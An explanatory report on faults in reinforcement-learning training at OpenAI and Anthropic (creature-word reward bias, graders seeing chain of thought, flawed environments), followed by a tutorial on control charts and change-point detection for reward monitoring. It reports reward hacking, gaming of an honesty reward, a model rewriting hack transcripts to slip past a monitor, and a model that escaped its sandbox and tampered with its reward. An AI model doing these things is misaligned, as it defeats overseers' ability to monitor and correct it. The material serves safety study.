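The next OpenAI case began with a much smaller effect and lasted for months. After GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, and OpenAI began checking for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen a few mentions of goblins and gremlins asked for those words to be included. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen 175% since the launch, and use of "gremlin" 52%. The increases didn't look especially alarming, and the habit continued.

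With GPT-5.4, staff and users noticed a bigger increase, and this time OpenAI found where it was concentrated. One of ChatGPT's selectable personalities, "Nerdy", produced 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of mentions of goblins. Per response, that is about 78 times the rate in the rest of ChatGPT. Its instructions asked for playful language, which explained some of the difference but not why the mentions were increasing from one model to the next.

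Engineers then used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to compare reinforcement learning outputs that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same task that didn't. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out, scoring the outputs with those words higher in 76.2% of the datasets they audited.

OpenAI applied this reward only when the Nerdy instructions were present, but the habit didn't stay there. During training, mentions rose by nearly the same proportion in samples without the instructions. OpenAI also reuses some of the policy's outputs as examples for later supervised training, in which a model learns to imitate text, so a tic that earns reward in one model can enter the examples for the next. The supervised training data for GPT-5.5 contained many goblins and gremlins, and a further search turned up raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. (Most of the frogs were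 legitimate.)

OpenAI withdrew the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward that favoured the creature words, and filtered out training data that contained them. GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause. It never had a Nerdy personality but still mentioned the creatures more than GPT-5.4 did. Employees noticed as soon as they began testing the model in Codex, and OpenAI added an instruction to suppress the habit.

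OpenAI contrasts this fault with bugs that cause an evaluation to collapse or a training metric to spike. A spike was unlikely here because the effect on mean reward would have been small. Suppose that outputs mentioning a creature earn an extra 0.05 points, and that their share of a batch grows from 1% to 10%. The mean reward rises by only 0.0045, and people want reward to rise during training. A count of unusual words would show a tenfold increase, but someone would first have to think of counting them.

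The case is hard to classify. OpenAI says it unknowingly gave particularly high rewards to creature metaphors. If that description is right, the reward was corrupted in the strict sense, because the designers meant to score playfulness and the grader was also scoring vocabulary. The audit is weaker evidence for this than it looks, because the 76.2% is a share of datasets and doesn't measure how large the advantage was in any of them. The responses with goblins may also have been more playful in general, in which case they deserved some of the extra reward.

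### Graders that received the model's reasoning

Many current models write out their reasoning, called the chain of thought (CoT), before they answer. Safety researchers value this text because it sometimes shows what a model is about to do. Anthropic tries to base reward on a model's actions and answers, not its reasoning, because a model that earns or loses reward for its reasoning may learn to hide it. Anthropic (2025) added a paragraph to the system card for Claude Opus 4.5, its published assessment of the model, to make clear that it had continued this practice.

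The first departure that Anthropic disclosed for the next model, Claude Opus 4.6, affected less than 0.01% of rollouts. The model's *System Card* (2026), published in February, reports that a technical error let the reward take the reasoning into account in those rollouts. All of them involved simulated users asking for long reports on topics related to misuse, and they occurred disproportionately in the later parts of training.

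Two months later, Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable model released only to selected organisations, reported a much larger error. The code calculating rewards had access to the reasoning in about 8% of rollouts. This happened only in tasks that involved operating a computer through its graphical interface, office tasks, and a small set of science and mathematics environments. The error had also affected the training of Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, though Anthropic doesn't give a percentage for those models. The February system card had disclosed only the small error in Opus 4.6, presumably because nobody had found the larger one yet.

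The error corrupted the grader's input by including the model's reasoning in 8% of rollouts. Whether it also corrupted the reward depends on the grader. A program that compares the final answer with a key gives the same score with or without the reasoning, but a preference model could easily react to it, and Anthropic says that preference models received the text in some cases. The number of rollouts whose reward changed is therefore smaller than the number exposed, perhaps much smaller, and Anthropic hasn't published it. A graph of mean reward would not have revealed the error, because the affected scores would have looked like any others.

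Anthropic doesn't know whether the exposure changed how the model reasons. Paraphrasing the model's reasoning didn't reduce its ability to solve math problems, which suggests that it wasn't using a hidden code on those problems. But a paraphrase test can't detect thoughts the model has learned to leave out. Anthropic also gave the model secret side tasks to complete without alerting a monitor. In transcripts with long reasoning, it succeeded about 3.8% of the time, compared with about 0% for earlier models. Anthropic thinks the error plausibly affected this kind of secret-keeping, but a more capable model might have improved anyway.

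According to Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, OpenAI accidentally showed language-model graders the models' reasoning during some of the training of its recent models, including in 1.5% of rollouts for GPT-5.4 Thinking. OpenAI discovered this when it built an automated system to detect such exposure and ran it on past training runs. The company found no easily measured effect on the graders' scores, and a standard measure of how much a model's reasoning reveals stayed fairly constant over the affected stages.

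Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies AI safety, considers this moderately strong evidence that little harm was done. It also describes a case that the evidence would not reveal. Suppose the policy mentioned a dangerous goal in 0.1% of the affected rollouts, or about 15 in every million rollouts overall, and the grader penalised it only in those rollouts. Training might still teach the policy to stop mentioning the goal, and neither of OpenAI's measurements would change noticeably. Redwood puts the probability of an outcome of this general kind at roughly 3%.

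### Was the exposure easy to prevent?

Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* is much harsher on Anthropic. It counts the two technical errors as independent incidents and adds an earlier exposure in Claude Opus 4 that seems to have come from unclear priorities about whether to avoid it. Redwood argues that Anthropic should have reworked its process after the small Opus 4.6 error so that it couldn't happen again.

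Redwood estimates that noticing the larger error in Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 should have taken a few person-hours, for instance by reading 100 random grader inputs, and that a process to catch most such faults before training would have taken a couple of person-weeks. Redwood also suggests an automatic test in which an engineer changes only the reasoning in stored rollouts and scores them again. If the reward changes by more than the grader's ordinary randomness, the grader is using text it should never have received.

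These estimates come from outsiders who say they are speculating about what happened inside the company. They are also easier to make in hindsight. Redwood acknowledges that a person reading 100 grader inputs would catch the error only if someone had told them that reasoning text shouldn't be there. A check of that size would probably have missed the smaller error. Still, the test with altered reasoning takes little work and doesn't depend on luck, and it's hard to see a good reason for not having run it on models this important.

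Redwood guesses that many groups were building environments in parallel and nobody was responsible for checking that every environment kept the reasoning out. Anthropic's own explanation is compatible with that. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) traces the leak to several misconfigurations in the software that runs its environments, and says that the search exposed other problems caused by a buildup of messy code.

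Redwood praises Anthropic for disclosing the errors and doesn't regard them as typical of Anthropic's safety work. Anthropic's case that its models are safe didn't rely much on readable reasoning, so keeping the reasoning readable wasn't a top priority. One Redwood researcher suspects that Claude's reasoning reveals less than that of OpenAI's models mainly for reasons other than these errors. The larger worry is that a company can't fully trust its own safety tests if it can't confirm that training went as planned.

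### Faulty environments at Anthropic

Some of the other faults in Anthropic's training runs were in the tasks. While reviewing training data for Opus 4.6, staff found transcripts in which the model switched repeatedly between two answers, often in apparent distress. Anthropic calls this "answer thrashing". In one example, the model repeatedly calculates that the area of a triangle is 24 but keeps writing 48, writes that its fingers are possessed, and submits 48.

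Thrashing often occurred on problems where the answer key used for the reward was wrong. On such a problem, the correct answer earns nothing and one particular wrong answer earns full marks. This is reward corruption in the strict sense, but limited to single problems. It has almost no effect on the mean reward of a large batch, and that effect fades as the policy learns the wrong answer. Complaints in the model's output were a better signal of the problem than any of the usual graphs.

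In February 2026, Anthropic discarded three days of reinforcement learning on Mythos Preview after seeing signs of reward hacking. The model had started writing notes to "the reviewer" in its code comments and replies, even in tasks that mentioned no reviewer. The habit had spread from environments that did mention one. The model had also learned to game a reward for honesty by adding excessive disclaimers. Anthropic returned to a checkpoint (a saved copy of the model) from before the behaviour appeared, changed the environments, and resumed training.

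If that checkpoint predates the behaviour, at most about three days of training passed between the first signs that the model had learned it and the decision to stop. Anthropic doesn't give the dates, but its *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview records that staff began using an early version on 24 February, so this happened shortly before or after internal use began. Strange text prompted the rollback, and Anthropic mentions no graph. Later checks still found some reward hacking in the run, and Anthropic believes that it reduced the direct effects without eliminating them.

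Anthropic didn't detect Claude Sonnet 3.7's tendency to hack its rewards until late in training, and it has been building monitors for reward hacking since that model. By 2026, an automated system reviewed every environment before and during a run. Anthropic tested a key part of this monitoring on a set of realistic reward hacks, and it detected about 90% of them often enough to rate each as a severe issue. It didn't reliably catch some hacks that would look like competent work, such as completing only the part of a task that would be graded, or stating a wrong answer so confidently that the grader accepted it.

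Anthropic then had Mythos Preview rewrite the transcripts of detected hacks to make them harder to spot. A single rewrite lowered detection rates by 1% to 60%, but never enough to prevent a severe rating. When the model had up to 50 attempts and could see the monitor's reasoning between rounds, about 40% of the hacks escaped that rating. Anthropic considers this second condition unrealistically hard, since it doesn't train the model against the monitor.

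By spring, Anthropic was producing environments faster than it could vet them, because a person had to rule on each flag. In April it froze all changes to its production environments for about a month. During the freeze, engineers rebuilt the underlying software, wrote a specification that every reward now has to follow, and replaced the review process. They flagged more than 10% of the environments in use for faults such as hackable rewards, broken tasks and wrong settings, and returned each one to training only after repairing it. Anthropic doesn't break this figure down, so the share with a wrong reward in the strict sense is unknown.

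Anthropic found that human reviewers had dismissed some of the monitors' correct flags as false positives, so flawed environments stayed in training longer than they should have. This is an understandable mistake for an overloaded team with many flags to review, and a more sensitive detector would only have lengthened the queue. Anthropic is tightening the rules for dismissing a flag and trying to make its monitors more precise.

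To test how hackable environments affect a model, Anthropic deliberately trained one on 80 real environments that earlier models had hacked or reviewers had found to be hackable. In simulations, the model broke out of its restricted test system, attacked other computers, tampered with its own reward function and, to satisfy a grader, gave advice on building bioweapons. Neither the same model before this training nor several of Anthropic's public models misbehaved to that degree. The experiment used a high concentration of flawed environments, so it shows the direction of the effect but not how large it would be in a production run where one environment in ten is flawed.

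### How each fault came to light

In the table, a numerical alarm means a warning from a monitored statistic during training or, for GPT-4o, during the tests before release.

| Fault | Duration | Means of discovery | Did a numerical alarm fire? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 sign error | One run, overnight | Researchers saw the result after training | None reported |
| GPT-2 labellers rewarding copying | The whole summarisation project | Researchers analysed the finished models | None reported |
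| GPT-4o sycophancy | About five days in public, from first rollout to full reversal | User feedback and internal signals after release | No, the tests looked good |
| Creature words | At least November 2025 to March 2026 | Users and staff noticed, then word counts and an audit of rewards | No |
| Reasoning exposed in under 0.01% of Opus 4.6 rollouts | Mostly late in the run | Not published | None reported |
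| Reasoning exposed in about 8% of Mythos Preview rollouts | Training of at least three models | Not published | None reported |
| Reasoning exposed in OpenAI models | Not published | Automated scan of past runs | None reported during training |
| Wrong answer keys, Opus 4.6 | Not published | Review of training transcripts | None reported |
| Reward hacking, Mythos Preview | Up to about three days of training | Odd notes and disclaimers in the model's outputs | None reported |
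| Flawed environments at Anthropic | Not published | Automated review and a month-long audit | Automated flags, some of which reviewers dismissed |

The flags in the last row came from software that reviews environments and transcripts, not from a limit on a running statistic. No developer in these cases reported that a control chart, or even a simple threshold on a graph, gave the first warning.

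Such alarms may still be useful, because the published cases are a selected sample. They can't include faults that nobody has noticed, and faults that an alarm catches within ten minutes rarely get a public post-mortem. All ten cases also come from two companies, which chose what to disclose.

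## How control charts and change-point detectors work

Numerical alarms for running processes began in factories. A machine's output varies from item to item even when nothing is wrong, and the machine may go out of adjustment at an unknown moment. The inspector wants to notice this quickly without stopping the line when the machine is working properly. An engineer watching the mean reward of a training run has the same problem, which statisticians call sequential, or quickest, change detection.

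In the standard version, observations arrive one at a time. They follow one distribution, f₀, up to a change point and another, f₁, after it. After each observation, the detector uses only the data so far to either raise an alarm or wait for the next observation.

Lowering a detector's threshold makes it respond sooner to a real change but also causes more false alarms. *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (Xie, Zou and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with a simulated series whose mean rises from 0 to 0.1 after 500 observations, with a standard deviation of 1 throughout. The shift is too small to see on a plot. A detector with a threshold of 2 raised the alarm 60 observations after the change. A threshold of 1 would have detected the change sooner but would also have caused a false alarm at observation 112.

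### Average run length and detection delay

The average run length, ARL0, is the expected number of checks before an alarm when nothing is wrong. Its reciprocal is the false-alarm rate. An ARL0 of 370 doesn't mean that the first 370 checks are safe, because the waiting time is roughly exponential. The chance of at least one false alarm within n checks is therefore about

1 − e^(−n / ARL0)

With an ARL0 (the average number of checks before a false alarm) of 370, the chance of a false alarm in the first 100 checks is 24%. Even with an ARL0 of 10,000, a run with 1,000 checks has about a 10% chance of a false alarm.

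Detection delay is the number of checks between the change and the alarm. E. S. Page, who introduced the cumulative sum in 1954, measured it for a change present from the first observation. Bartroff and Tartakovsky (2024), in *Beyond boundaries*, prefer the average delay for a change at any moment, given no false alarm before the change. No detector has the shortest delay for every possible moment of change, and much of the theory therefore deals with the worst case.

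### Three charts

The classical charts start by standardising each observation:

z_t = (x_t − μ₀) / σ₀

Here μ₀ and σ₀ are the mean and standard deviation of the healthy process. If mean reward normally varies around 0.70 with a standard deviation of 0.02, a value of 0.66 gives z = −2.

**The Shewhart chart.** Walter Shewhart's charts date from the 1920s and 1930s. The usual rule raises an alarm when z_t is above 3 or below −3. For normally distributed data, the probability of a false alarm is 0.0027 at each check, so ARL0 is 1/0.0027, or about 370 checks. If the mean rises by one standard deviation, the upper limit is two standard deviations above the new mean. The probability of an alarm is 0.0228 per check, and the average delay is 1/0.0228, or about 44 checks.

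This chart uses only the latest value, so ten mildly high values in a row do not trigger an alarm. Engineers sometimes add rules, such as an alarm after seven consecutive points on the same side of the centre line. According to a textbook chapter, *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*, such rules speed up detection but greatly shorten ARL0.

**The exponentially weighted moving average.** S. W. Roberts proposed this chart in 1959. It averages all the observations so far and gives the most weight to recent ones:

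E_t = λ z_t + (1 − λ) E_{t−1}, with E₀ = 0

The alarm goes off when the weighted average E_t is outside ± L √( λ/(2 − λ) · [1 − (1 − λ)^(2t)] ). With λ = 0.2, the latest value has a weight of 20%, and the two before it have weights of 16% and 12.8%. If L = 2.938, the limits widen from ±0.59 at the first check to about ±0.98 later on. With λ = 1, the chart is the same as Shewhart's.

**The cumulative sum.** Page's chart, often called CUSUM, adds up the evidence for a change and starts again whenever the total reaches zero:

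S_t = max(0, S_{t−1} + z_t − k), with S₀ = 0 and an alarm when S_t > h

The chart subtracts the allowance k at every check, so the sum keeps falling back toward zero in a healthy process. Engineers usually set k to half the shift they want to catch quickly, measured in standard deviations. This sum responds only to increases, so a two-sided chart runs a second sum with −z_t in place of z_t to catch decreases.

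### A cumulative sum by hand

In the textbook chapter's simulated series, the healthy mean is 50 and the standard deviation is 5. The first seven values come from the healthy process, and from the eighth onward the mean is 56.6, an increase of 1.32 standard deviations. The table shows the upper cumulative sum with k = 0.5 and h = 5, and the moving average with λ = 0.2.

| Check | Value | z_t | z_t − 0.5 | S_t | E_t |
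|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40.21 | −1.96 | −2.46 | 0.00 | −0.39 |
| 2 | 56.21 | 1.24 | 0.74 | 0.74 | −0.06 |
| 3 | 51.24 | 0.25 | −0.25 | 0.49 | 0.00 |
| 4 | 60.69 | 2.14 | 1.64 | 2.13 | 0.43 |
| 5 | 45.23 | −0.95 | −1.45 | 0.67 | 0.15 |
| 6 | 49.85 | −0.03 | −0.53 | 0.14 | 0.11 |
| 7 | 52.49 | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.14 | 0.19 |
| 8 | 59.76 | 1.95 | 1.45 | 1.59 | 0.54 |
| 9 | 59.46 | 1.89 | 1.39 | 2.99 | 0.81 |
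| 10 | 59.30 | 1.86 | 1.36 | 4.35 | 1.02 |
| 11 | 55.68 | 1.14 | 0.64 | 4.98 | |
| 12 | 57.16 | 1.43 | 0.93 | 5.91 | |

At the first check, the sum would be −2.46, so the rule sets it to zero. The high value at check 4 lifts it to 2.13, but ordinary values soon bring it back down. The sum rises at every check from 8 onward and passes 5 at check 12, the fifth observation after the change. The moving average passes its limit of 0.97 at check 10. A Shewhart chart raises no alarm, because no value is more than 2.14 standard deviations from 50.

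The sum also gives an estimate of when the change happened, which is just after the sum was last at zero. In this example, the estimate is check 2, which is six observations too early. The timing matters in a training run because an engineer needs to know which checkpoint predates the fault.

### How the charts compare

The textbook chapter gives average run lengths for normally distributed data. The first row is ARL0 and the others are average delays.

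| Shift in the mean (standard deviations) | Shewhart, limits at ±3 | Moving average, λ = 0.2, L = 2.938 | Two-sided cumulative sum, k = 0.5, h = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 370.4 | 465.5 | 465.4 |
| 0.5 | 155.2 | 40.4 | 38.0 |
| 1 | 43.9 | 10.4 | 10.4 |
| 2 | 6.3 | 3.7 | 4.0 |
| 3 | 2.0 | 2.4 | 2.6 |
| 5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 1.7 |

For a shift of one standard deviation, the cumulative sum is about four times as fast as the Shewhart chart and has fewer false alarms. Widening the Shewhart limits to ±3.07 would match the cumulative sum's ARL0 but raise the Shewhart chart's average delay to about 52 checks. The cumulative sum and the moving average perform about equally well. The statistical software maker JMP gives the same figures for the cumulative sum in its guide *Using ARL (Average Run Length) to determine the performance of a control chart*, and reports that the Shewhart chart becomes faster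 at shifts of about 2.5 standard deviations.

A cumulative sum can also start at h/2 instead of zero. If a one-standard-deviation shift is present from the start, this cuts the average detection delay from 10.4 checks to 6.4. It reduces ARL0 only from 465 to 430. This head start is useful after a repair, when the fault may still be there.

Some faults change how much a signal varies without moving its mean. A standard way to detect them is to chart (√|z_t| − 0.822) / 0.349, which is roughly normal in a healthy process and rises on average when the spread grows. When both charts track this quantity with an ARL0 of about 251, a cumulative sum takes 34 checks on average to detect a 32% increase in standard deviation, while a Shewhart chart takes 158.

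All these figures are calculated as if the engineer knows μ₀ and σ₀ exactly. Underestimating σ₀ by 10% narrows the Shewhart limits to ±2.7 true standard deviations and cuts ARL0 from 370 to 144. In the textbook's example, an engineer with a baseline of 100 observations has to set the moving average's L to 3.384 instead of 2.938 to be 90% sure of an ARL0 of at least 465. The calculations also treat observations as independent and without trend, which describes most training data poorly.

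### What Lorden and Moustakides proved

Page designed the cumulative sum largely by intuition. Its theoretical justification comes from the log-likelihood ratio, which measures how much better the changed distribution explains an observation than the healthy one does:

ℓ(x) = log( f₁(x) / f₀(x) )

The average of ℓ is negative before the change and positive after it. The general form of Page's chart adds up the values of ℓ and resets the total to zero whenever it falls below zero. If the data are normal and the mean rises by δ standard deviations, then ℓ = δ(z − δ/2). Dividing by δ gives z − δ/2, which is why k should be half the shift.

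Lorden (1971), in *Procedures for Reacting to a Change in Distribution*, asked which detector has the shortest worst-case delay among all those whose ARL0 is at least a chosen value γ. The worst case covers both the time of the change and the observations before it, such as a run of low values that leaves the sum at zero just before the mean rises. Lorden proved that the cumulative sum is asymptotically optimal, meaning the ratio of its worst-case delay to the best achievable one approaches 1 as γ grows.

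Part of the proof uses a test that detects f₁ in a stream of data and has a probability of at most α of ever raising a false alarm. A new copy of the test starts at every observation, and the combined detector raises an alarm as soon as any copy does. Lorden showed that this detector has an ARL0 of at least 1/α and detects a change at least as fast, on average, as a single copy started when the change occurred. The cumulative sum is a detector of this kind, and it needs only one running total.

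In 1986, George Moustakides strengthened the result by proving that the cumulative sum is exactly optimal by Lorden's criterion for every γ ≥ 1, provided that the threshold makes ARL0 equal to γ (Bartroff and Tartakovsky).

Both theorems make the strong assumptions that the observations are independent, the engineer knows f₀ and f₁ exactly, and the change is abrupt and permanent. Neither theorem covers a two-sided chart or one tuned to a shift of the wrong size. The worst-case criterion is also pessimistic, and other detectors do better by other measures. For a given false-alarm rate, for example, the Shewhart chart has the highest probability of detecting a change at the first affected observation.

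### How long detection takes

Lorden's result also gives a simple approximation for the delay of the best possible detector:

delay ≈ log(ARL0) / D(f₁‖f₀)

D(f₁‖f₀), the average value of ℓ after the change, is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the changed distribution from the healthy one. A KL penalty on a policy uses the same quantity, but here it compares two distributions of a monitored signal. In the formula, the total has to reach about log(ARL0), and it gains D per observation on average.

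For normally distributed data with a constant standard deviation, a shift of δ standard deviations gives D = δ²/2. With δ = 1 and an ARL0 of 10,000, the delay is 9.21 / 0.5, or about 18 checks. Making false alarms ten times rarer adds fewer than 5 checks, while halving the shift quadruples the delay to about 74. Making false alarms rare therefore adds little delay, and monitoring a signal that the fault shifts further shortens the delay considerably.

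The formula is only accurate when ARL0 is very large. A closer approximation gives about 15 checks for the same example, and for the two-sided chart in the table the formula gives 12.3 when the true delay is 10.4. Small shifts are worse. In the simulated series from Xie and colleagues, D is only 0.005. The threshold of 2 gives an ARL0 of about 1,000, for which the formula predicts a delay of almost 1,400 observations, but the actual average is nearer 250. (The delay of 60 in their plot was lucky.)

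The formula also applies to pass/fail rewards. If an inversion turns a 70% pass rate into 30%, D is 0.34 per rollout, and detection takes about 27 independent rollouts at an ARL0 of 10,000 rollouts. At a 50% pass rate, the inversion leaves the distribution of delivered rewards unchanged, so D is zero and the delay is infinite. No detector can then find the inversion from these rewards alone until the policy starts to respond to it.

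The engineer rarely knows both the healthy and the changed distribution. *Asymptotically optimal sequential change detection for bounded means* (2026) covers the case where the data, like many rewards, stay within a fixed range and the engineer can specify only a set of possible healthy distributions. The smallest divergence from the changed distribution to any member of that set then replaces D. Knowing less about healthy behaviour means specifying a larger set, which lengthens the delay.

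### Shifts of unknown size

A cumulative sum tuned to a one-standard-deviation shift is slower than necessary for other shifts. The generalised likelihood-ratio test avoids the choice by trying every possible change point and every possible size of shift, and using the combination that fits best. Gerogiannis, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Detection Augmented Learning In Non-Stationary Bandit Environments*, give a version that doesn't need a known baseline. For each way of splitting n observations into the first j and the rest, it calculates

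G_j = j · kl(mean of first j, overall mean) + (n − j) · kl(mean of the rest, overall mean)

For standardised normal data, kl(a, b) is (a − b)²/2. The alarm goes off if any G_j exceeds a threshold that depends on n and the acceptable probability of a false alarm over the whole run.

In the 12-number example, the correct split, after the seventh value, gives G = 3.2. But splitting after the first value gives 4.1, because that value happened to be very low and the test treats it as the entire healthy period. If the test can use the known baseline of zero, it can score the last m observations by m · (their mean)²/2. The correct split then has the highest score, 6.8, so using the known baseline both strengthens the evidence and locates the change correctly.

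Lorden proved that a test of this type, with a known baseline, is asymptotically optimal for a broad family of distributions. The test has no simple one-line update, and the work at each check grows with the length of the history. This growth is a problem for a sensor producing thousands of readings a second, but it hardly matters for a training run with a few thousand steps. Searching only a recent window reduces the work.

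A change detector with theoretical guarantees may still not give a useful alarm. In *DARLING*, Gerogiannis, Huang and Veeravalli (2026) examined MASTER, an earlier method that detects changes in reinforcement learning by checking whether the learner has broken a theoretical performance bound. They calculated that in small tabular problems its detector could not fire until at least 1.4 × 10¹⁹ episodes had passed. Their own method applies mean-shift tests directly to reward samples, which it collects in separate probing episodes with random actions and never trains on. Each test covers one action in one situation, so the average reward it tracks doesn't depend on how good the policy has become.

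### Bayesian detection

A Bayesian detector calculates the probability that a change has already happened. If the engineer knows f₀ and f₁, and the change is equally likely at every step until it occurs, then raising an alarm when this probability passes a threshold gives the shortest average delay for a given probability of a false alarm. Albert Shiryaev proved this in 1963.

Adams and MacKay (2007), in *Bayesian Online Changepoint Detection*, drop the requirement that f₁ be known and allow any number of changes. Their method keeps a probability for each possible run length, the number of observations since the last change. (This has nothing to do with average run length.) At every step it does four things:

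1. For each run length r, calculate how likely the new observation is, given the last r observations.
2. Multiply the old probability of r by this likelihood and by 1 − H, where H is the chance of a change at any step. The result is the weight for run length r + 1.
3. Multiply by H instead and add up the results over all r. This is the weight for run length 0, meaning that a new segment starts with the next observation.
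4. Divide all the weights by their total so that they add up to 1.

Suppose that H is 1/250 and that, after a long healthy run, the detector predicts values with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. If a change occurs, the new mean is drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 3. Before the next observation, the probability that a new segment has begun is 0.4%. An observation of 3 raises it to about 7%, and an observation of 4 raises it to about 63%. An observation of 3, which is at the limit of a Shewhart chart, is therefore weak evidence of a change here, because changes are rare.

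Adams and MacKay tried the method on well-drilling measurements, share prices during the Watergate affair and the oil embargo, and a century of coal-mining disasters. The drops in run length matched the abrupt changes in the well data, but they did not measure a false-alarm rate or detection delay on any of the datasets. The method outputs probabilities, so the engineer must choose an alarm threshold and find its ARL0 by simulation. It also assumes that observations within each segment are independent, and H is usually a guess.

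*Thompson Sampling in Switching Environments with Bayesian Online Change Point Detection* (2013) notes that Paul Fearnhead and Zhen Liu independently derived the same calculation, then applies it to streams of rewards.

### Comparing two windows

A window detector asks whether recent data look different from slightly older data. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov version uses the largest gap between two cumulative distributions:

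D_KS = max over x of | F_old(x) − F_recent(x) |

F(x) is the share of values in a window that are no greater than x. The gap is 0 for identical windows and 1 if every value in one is below every value in the other. Because the gap depends on the whole distributions, it can respond to a change in spread or shape even when the mean stays the same, and computing it requires no model of either distribution.

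Saberi Khomami and Vassileva ran a change-point detector on rewards during training in *Online Change-point Detection for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026). Two small agents learned a game in which one tells the other which landmark to approach. At episode 20,000, the researchers nearly inverted the reward by making the landmark farthest from the original goal the new target. They tested three inputs to the detector, with three runs each.

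| Input to the detector | Average alarms before the change | Average delay (episodes) |
|---|---|---|
| Reward for each episode | 0 | 18,424, in the only run that detected the change |
| Average of the last 8 rewards | 298 | 104 |
| Recent variability of that average | 11 | 251 |

The delay of 104 episodes is weak evidence of detection, because this detector had already been raising a false alarm about every 67 episodes and would probably have raised one that soon by chance. It raises false alarms this often because neighbouring averages share seven of their eight rewards, so they move together, and the two windows can differ even when nothing has changed. The third input caused a false alarm only about every 1,900 episodes, so its delay of 251 is much better evidence of detection, although the delay varied widely between runs.

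The detector failed on the unsmoothed rewards because its alarm threshold was too high. The threshold was √(−ln α / m), which is 0.92 for α = 0.0002 and the m = 10 values in the recent window. The values in the two windows therefore had to be almost completely separate to raise an alarm. Noisy individual rewards usually overlap more than that, even after a large change in their mean.

### Sudden inversion and slow drift

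For a full inversion, the choice of signal matters more than the choice of detector. If the mean reward has a standard deviation of 0.02 between steps and an inversion drops it from 0.70 to 0.30, z is −20. All three classical charts raise an alarm at the first check, so the simplest, a Shewhart chart, is enough.

The choice of detector matters more when only part of the reward is wrong. The sign error in one of 21 environments, described earlier, lowered the overall mean by about 0.02, which would be one standard deviation here. A cumulative sum would take about 10 checks to find it and a Shewhart chart about 44. If the policy's learning brings the mean back to normal after 30 steps, the Shewhart chart will probably miss the fault. The theorems do not cover this case because they assume that the change is permanent. A generalised likelihood-ratio test is also a good choice, since the size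 of a partial inversion is hard to predict, and a Bayesian detector suits faults that come and go abruptly.

For slow drift, a cumulative sum or a moving average with a small λ works better. JMP's *CUSUM Control Charts*, a software manual, recommends cumulative sums for gradual drift and small shifts. Suppose a signal drifts upward by 0.01 standard deviations per check. Ignoring noise, a cumulative sum with k = 0.5 and h = 5 raises an alarm at check 82, when the mean has moved by 0.82 standard deviations. A Shewhart chart has only about a 1.5% chance of an alarm at that check. A smaller k would make the cumulative sum respond sooner, but h would have to rise to keep the same ARL0.

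Window detectors are a poor choice for slow drift because the older window drifts along with the recent one. With the window sizes that Saberi Khomami and Vassileva used, the old and recent values are on average about 12 checks apart, so the same drift produces a difference of only 0.12 standard deviations, however long it continues. A Bayesian detector has a milder form of this problem, since it estimates each segment's mean from the data and can include part of the drift in that estimate. A cumulative sum with a fixed baseline avoids the problem, but because the baseline is fixed, it will also raise an alarm when the mean reward rises because the policy is learning.

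## What normal means in a run that is supposed to change

False alarms caused by learning are one part of a broader argument that control charts can't work on reward streams at all:

1. A control chart needs a reference period in which the engineer knows that the process was healthy.
2. The healthy signal has to be stable, so that its mean and spread in the reference period still apply later.
3. The observations have to be roughly independent, or the calculated false-alarm rates are wrong.
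4. The rewards in a training run often meet none of these conditions.
5. A control chart on those rewards will therefore raise false alarms, miss faults, or both.

The argument holds against the simplest use of a chart, where an engineer plots mean reward and sets limits from the run's first hundred steps. It is weaker against charts that use a different baseline or plot a different quantity.

### Is there a healthy reference period?

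In the control chart literature, *Phase I* means checking past data to confirm that the process was in control and estimating its mean and spread. Phase II uses those estimates to monitor new data, so its success depends on Phase I, as *Phase I Distribution-Free Control Charts for Individual Observations Using Runs and Patterns* (2025) points out. A factory can collect Phase I data for weeks, but a new training run has no past data, so the obvious substitute is data from its first steps.

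If the code has swapped pass and fail since step 1, the run contains no change point, and its first hundred steps record only faulty behavior. Wu (2018), in *Distribution-Free Runs-Based Control Charts*, acknowledges this limitation in a chart that needs no target value. If the process is out of control from the beginning, the chart gives no signal unless a larger shift comes later. A fault that starts early and goes undetected also becomes part of the baseline. A long period without alarms can therefore mean either that the process is healthy or that the baseline includes a fault.

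Many faults are probably present from the start of a run, because engineers change code and settings between runs. The GPT-2 sign error, for example, came from a code refactor. Engineers can detect such faults only with a reference from outside the run, such as an item whose correct score is known, a trusted grader, or the record of an earlier healthy run.

The reference period also has to be long. Chang and Ghafariasl (2025), in *A Review of Artificial Intelligence Impacting Statistical Process Monitoring and Future Directions*, give a standard guideline of 100 to 125 observations. Lombard and Hawkins (2019), in *CUSUM Average Run Length*, put the requirement for cumulative sums at many hundreds. With fewer observations, estimated limits can make early false alarms more likely even when the average run length increases, according to *A Review of Measurement System Uncertainty Handoffs Across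 the Manufacturing Decision Lifecycle* (2026). This can happen because some baselines by chance give narrow limits and frequent alarms, while others give wide limits and very few alarms, which raises the average. A run of a few thousand steps can't easily spare several hundred for calibration, and the policy may be changing fastest during those steps.

### Is the signal stable?

Suppose mean reward starts at 0.400, varies between steps with a standard deviation of 0.02, and rises by 0.001 per step because the policy is learning. The table shows an upper cumulative sum with k = 0.5 and h = 5, computed without noise.

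| Check | Mean reward | Standard deviations above baseline | Cumulative sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.410 | 0.50 | 0.00 |
| 15 | 0.415 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 20 | 0.420 | 1.00 | 2.75 |
| 24 | 0.424 | 1.20 | 5.25 |

The alarm goes off at check 24, after an improvement that would be hard to see on a graph. A Shewhart chart has about an even chance of a false alarm by check 31.

One option is to watch only for decreases, since learning should raise the reward. This stops the false alarms, but the chart misses larger and larger drops as the reward rises. Once the reward has reached 0.60, a fault that cuts it to 0.50 still leaves it five standard deviations above the baseline, so the chart raises no alarm.

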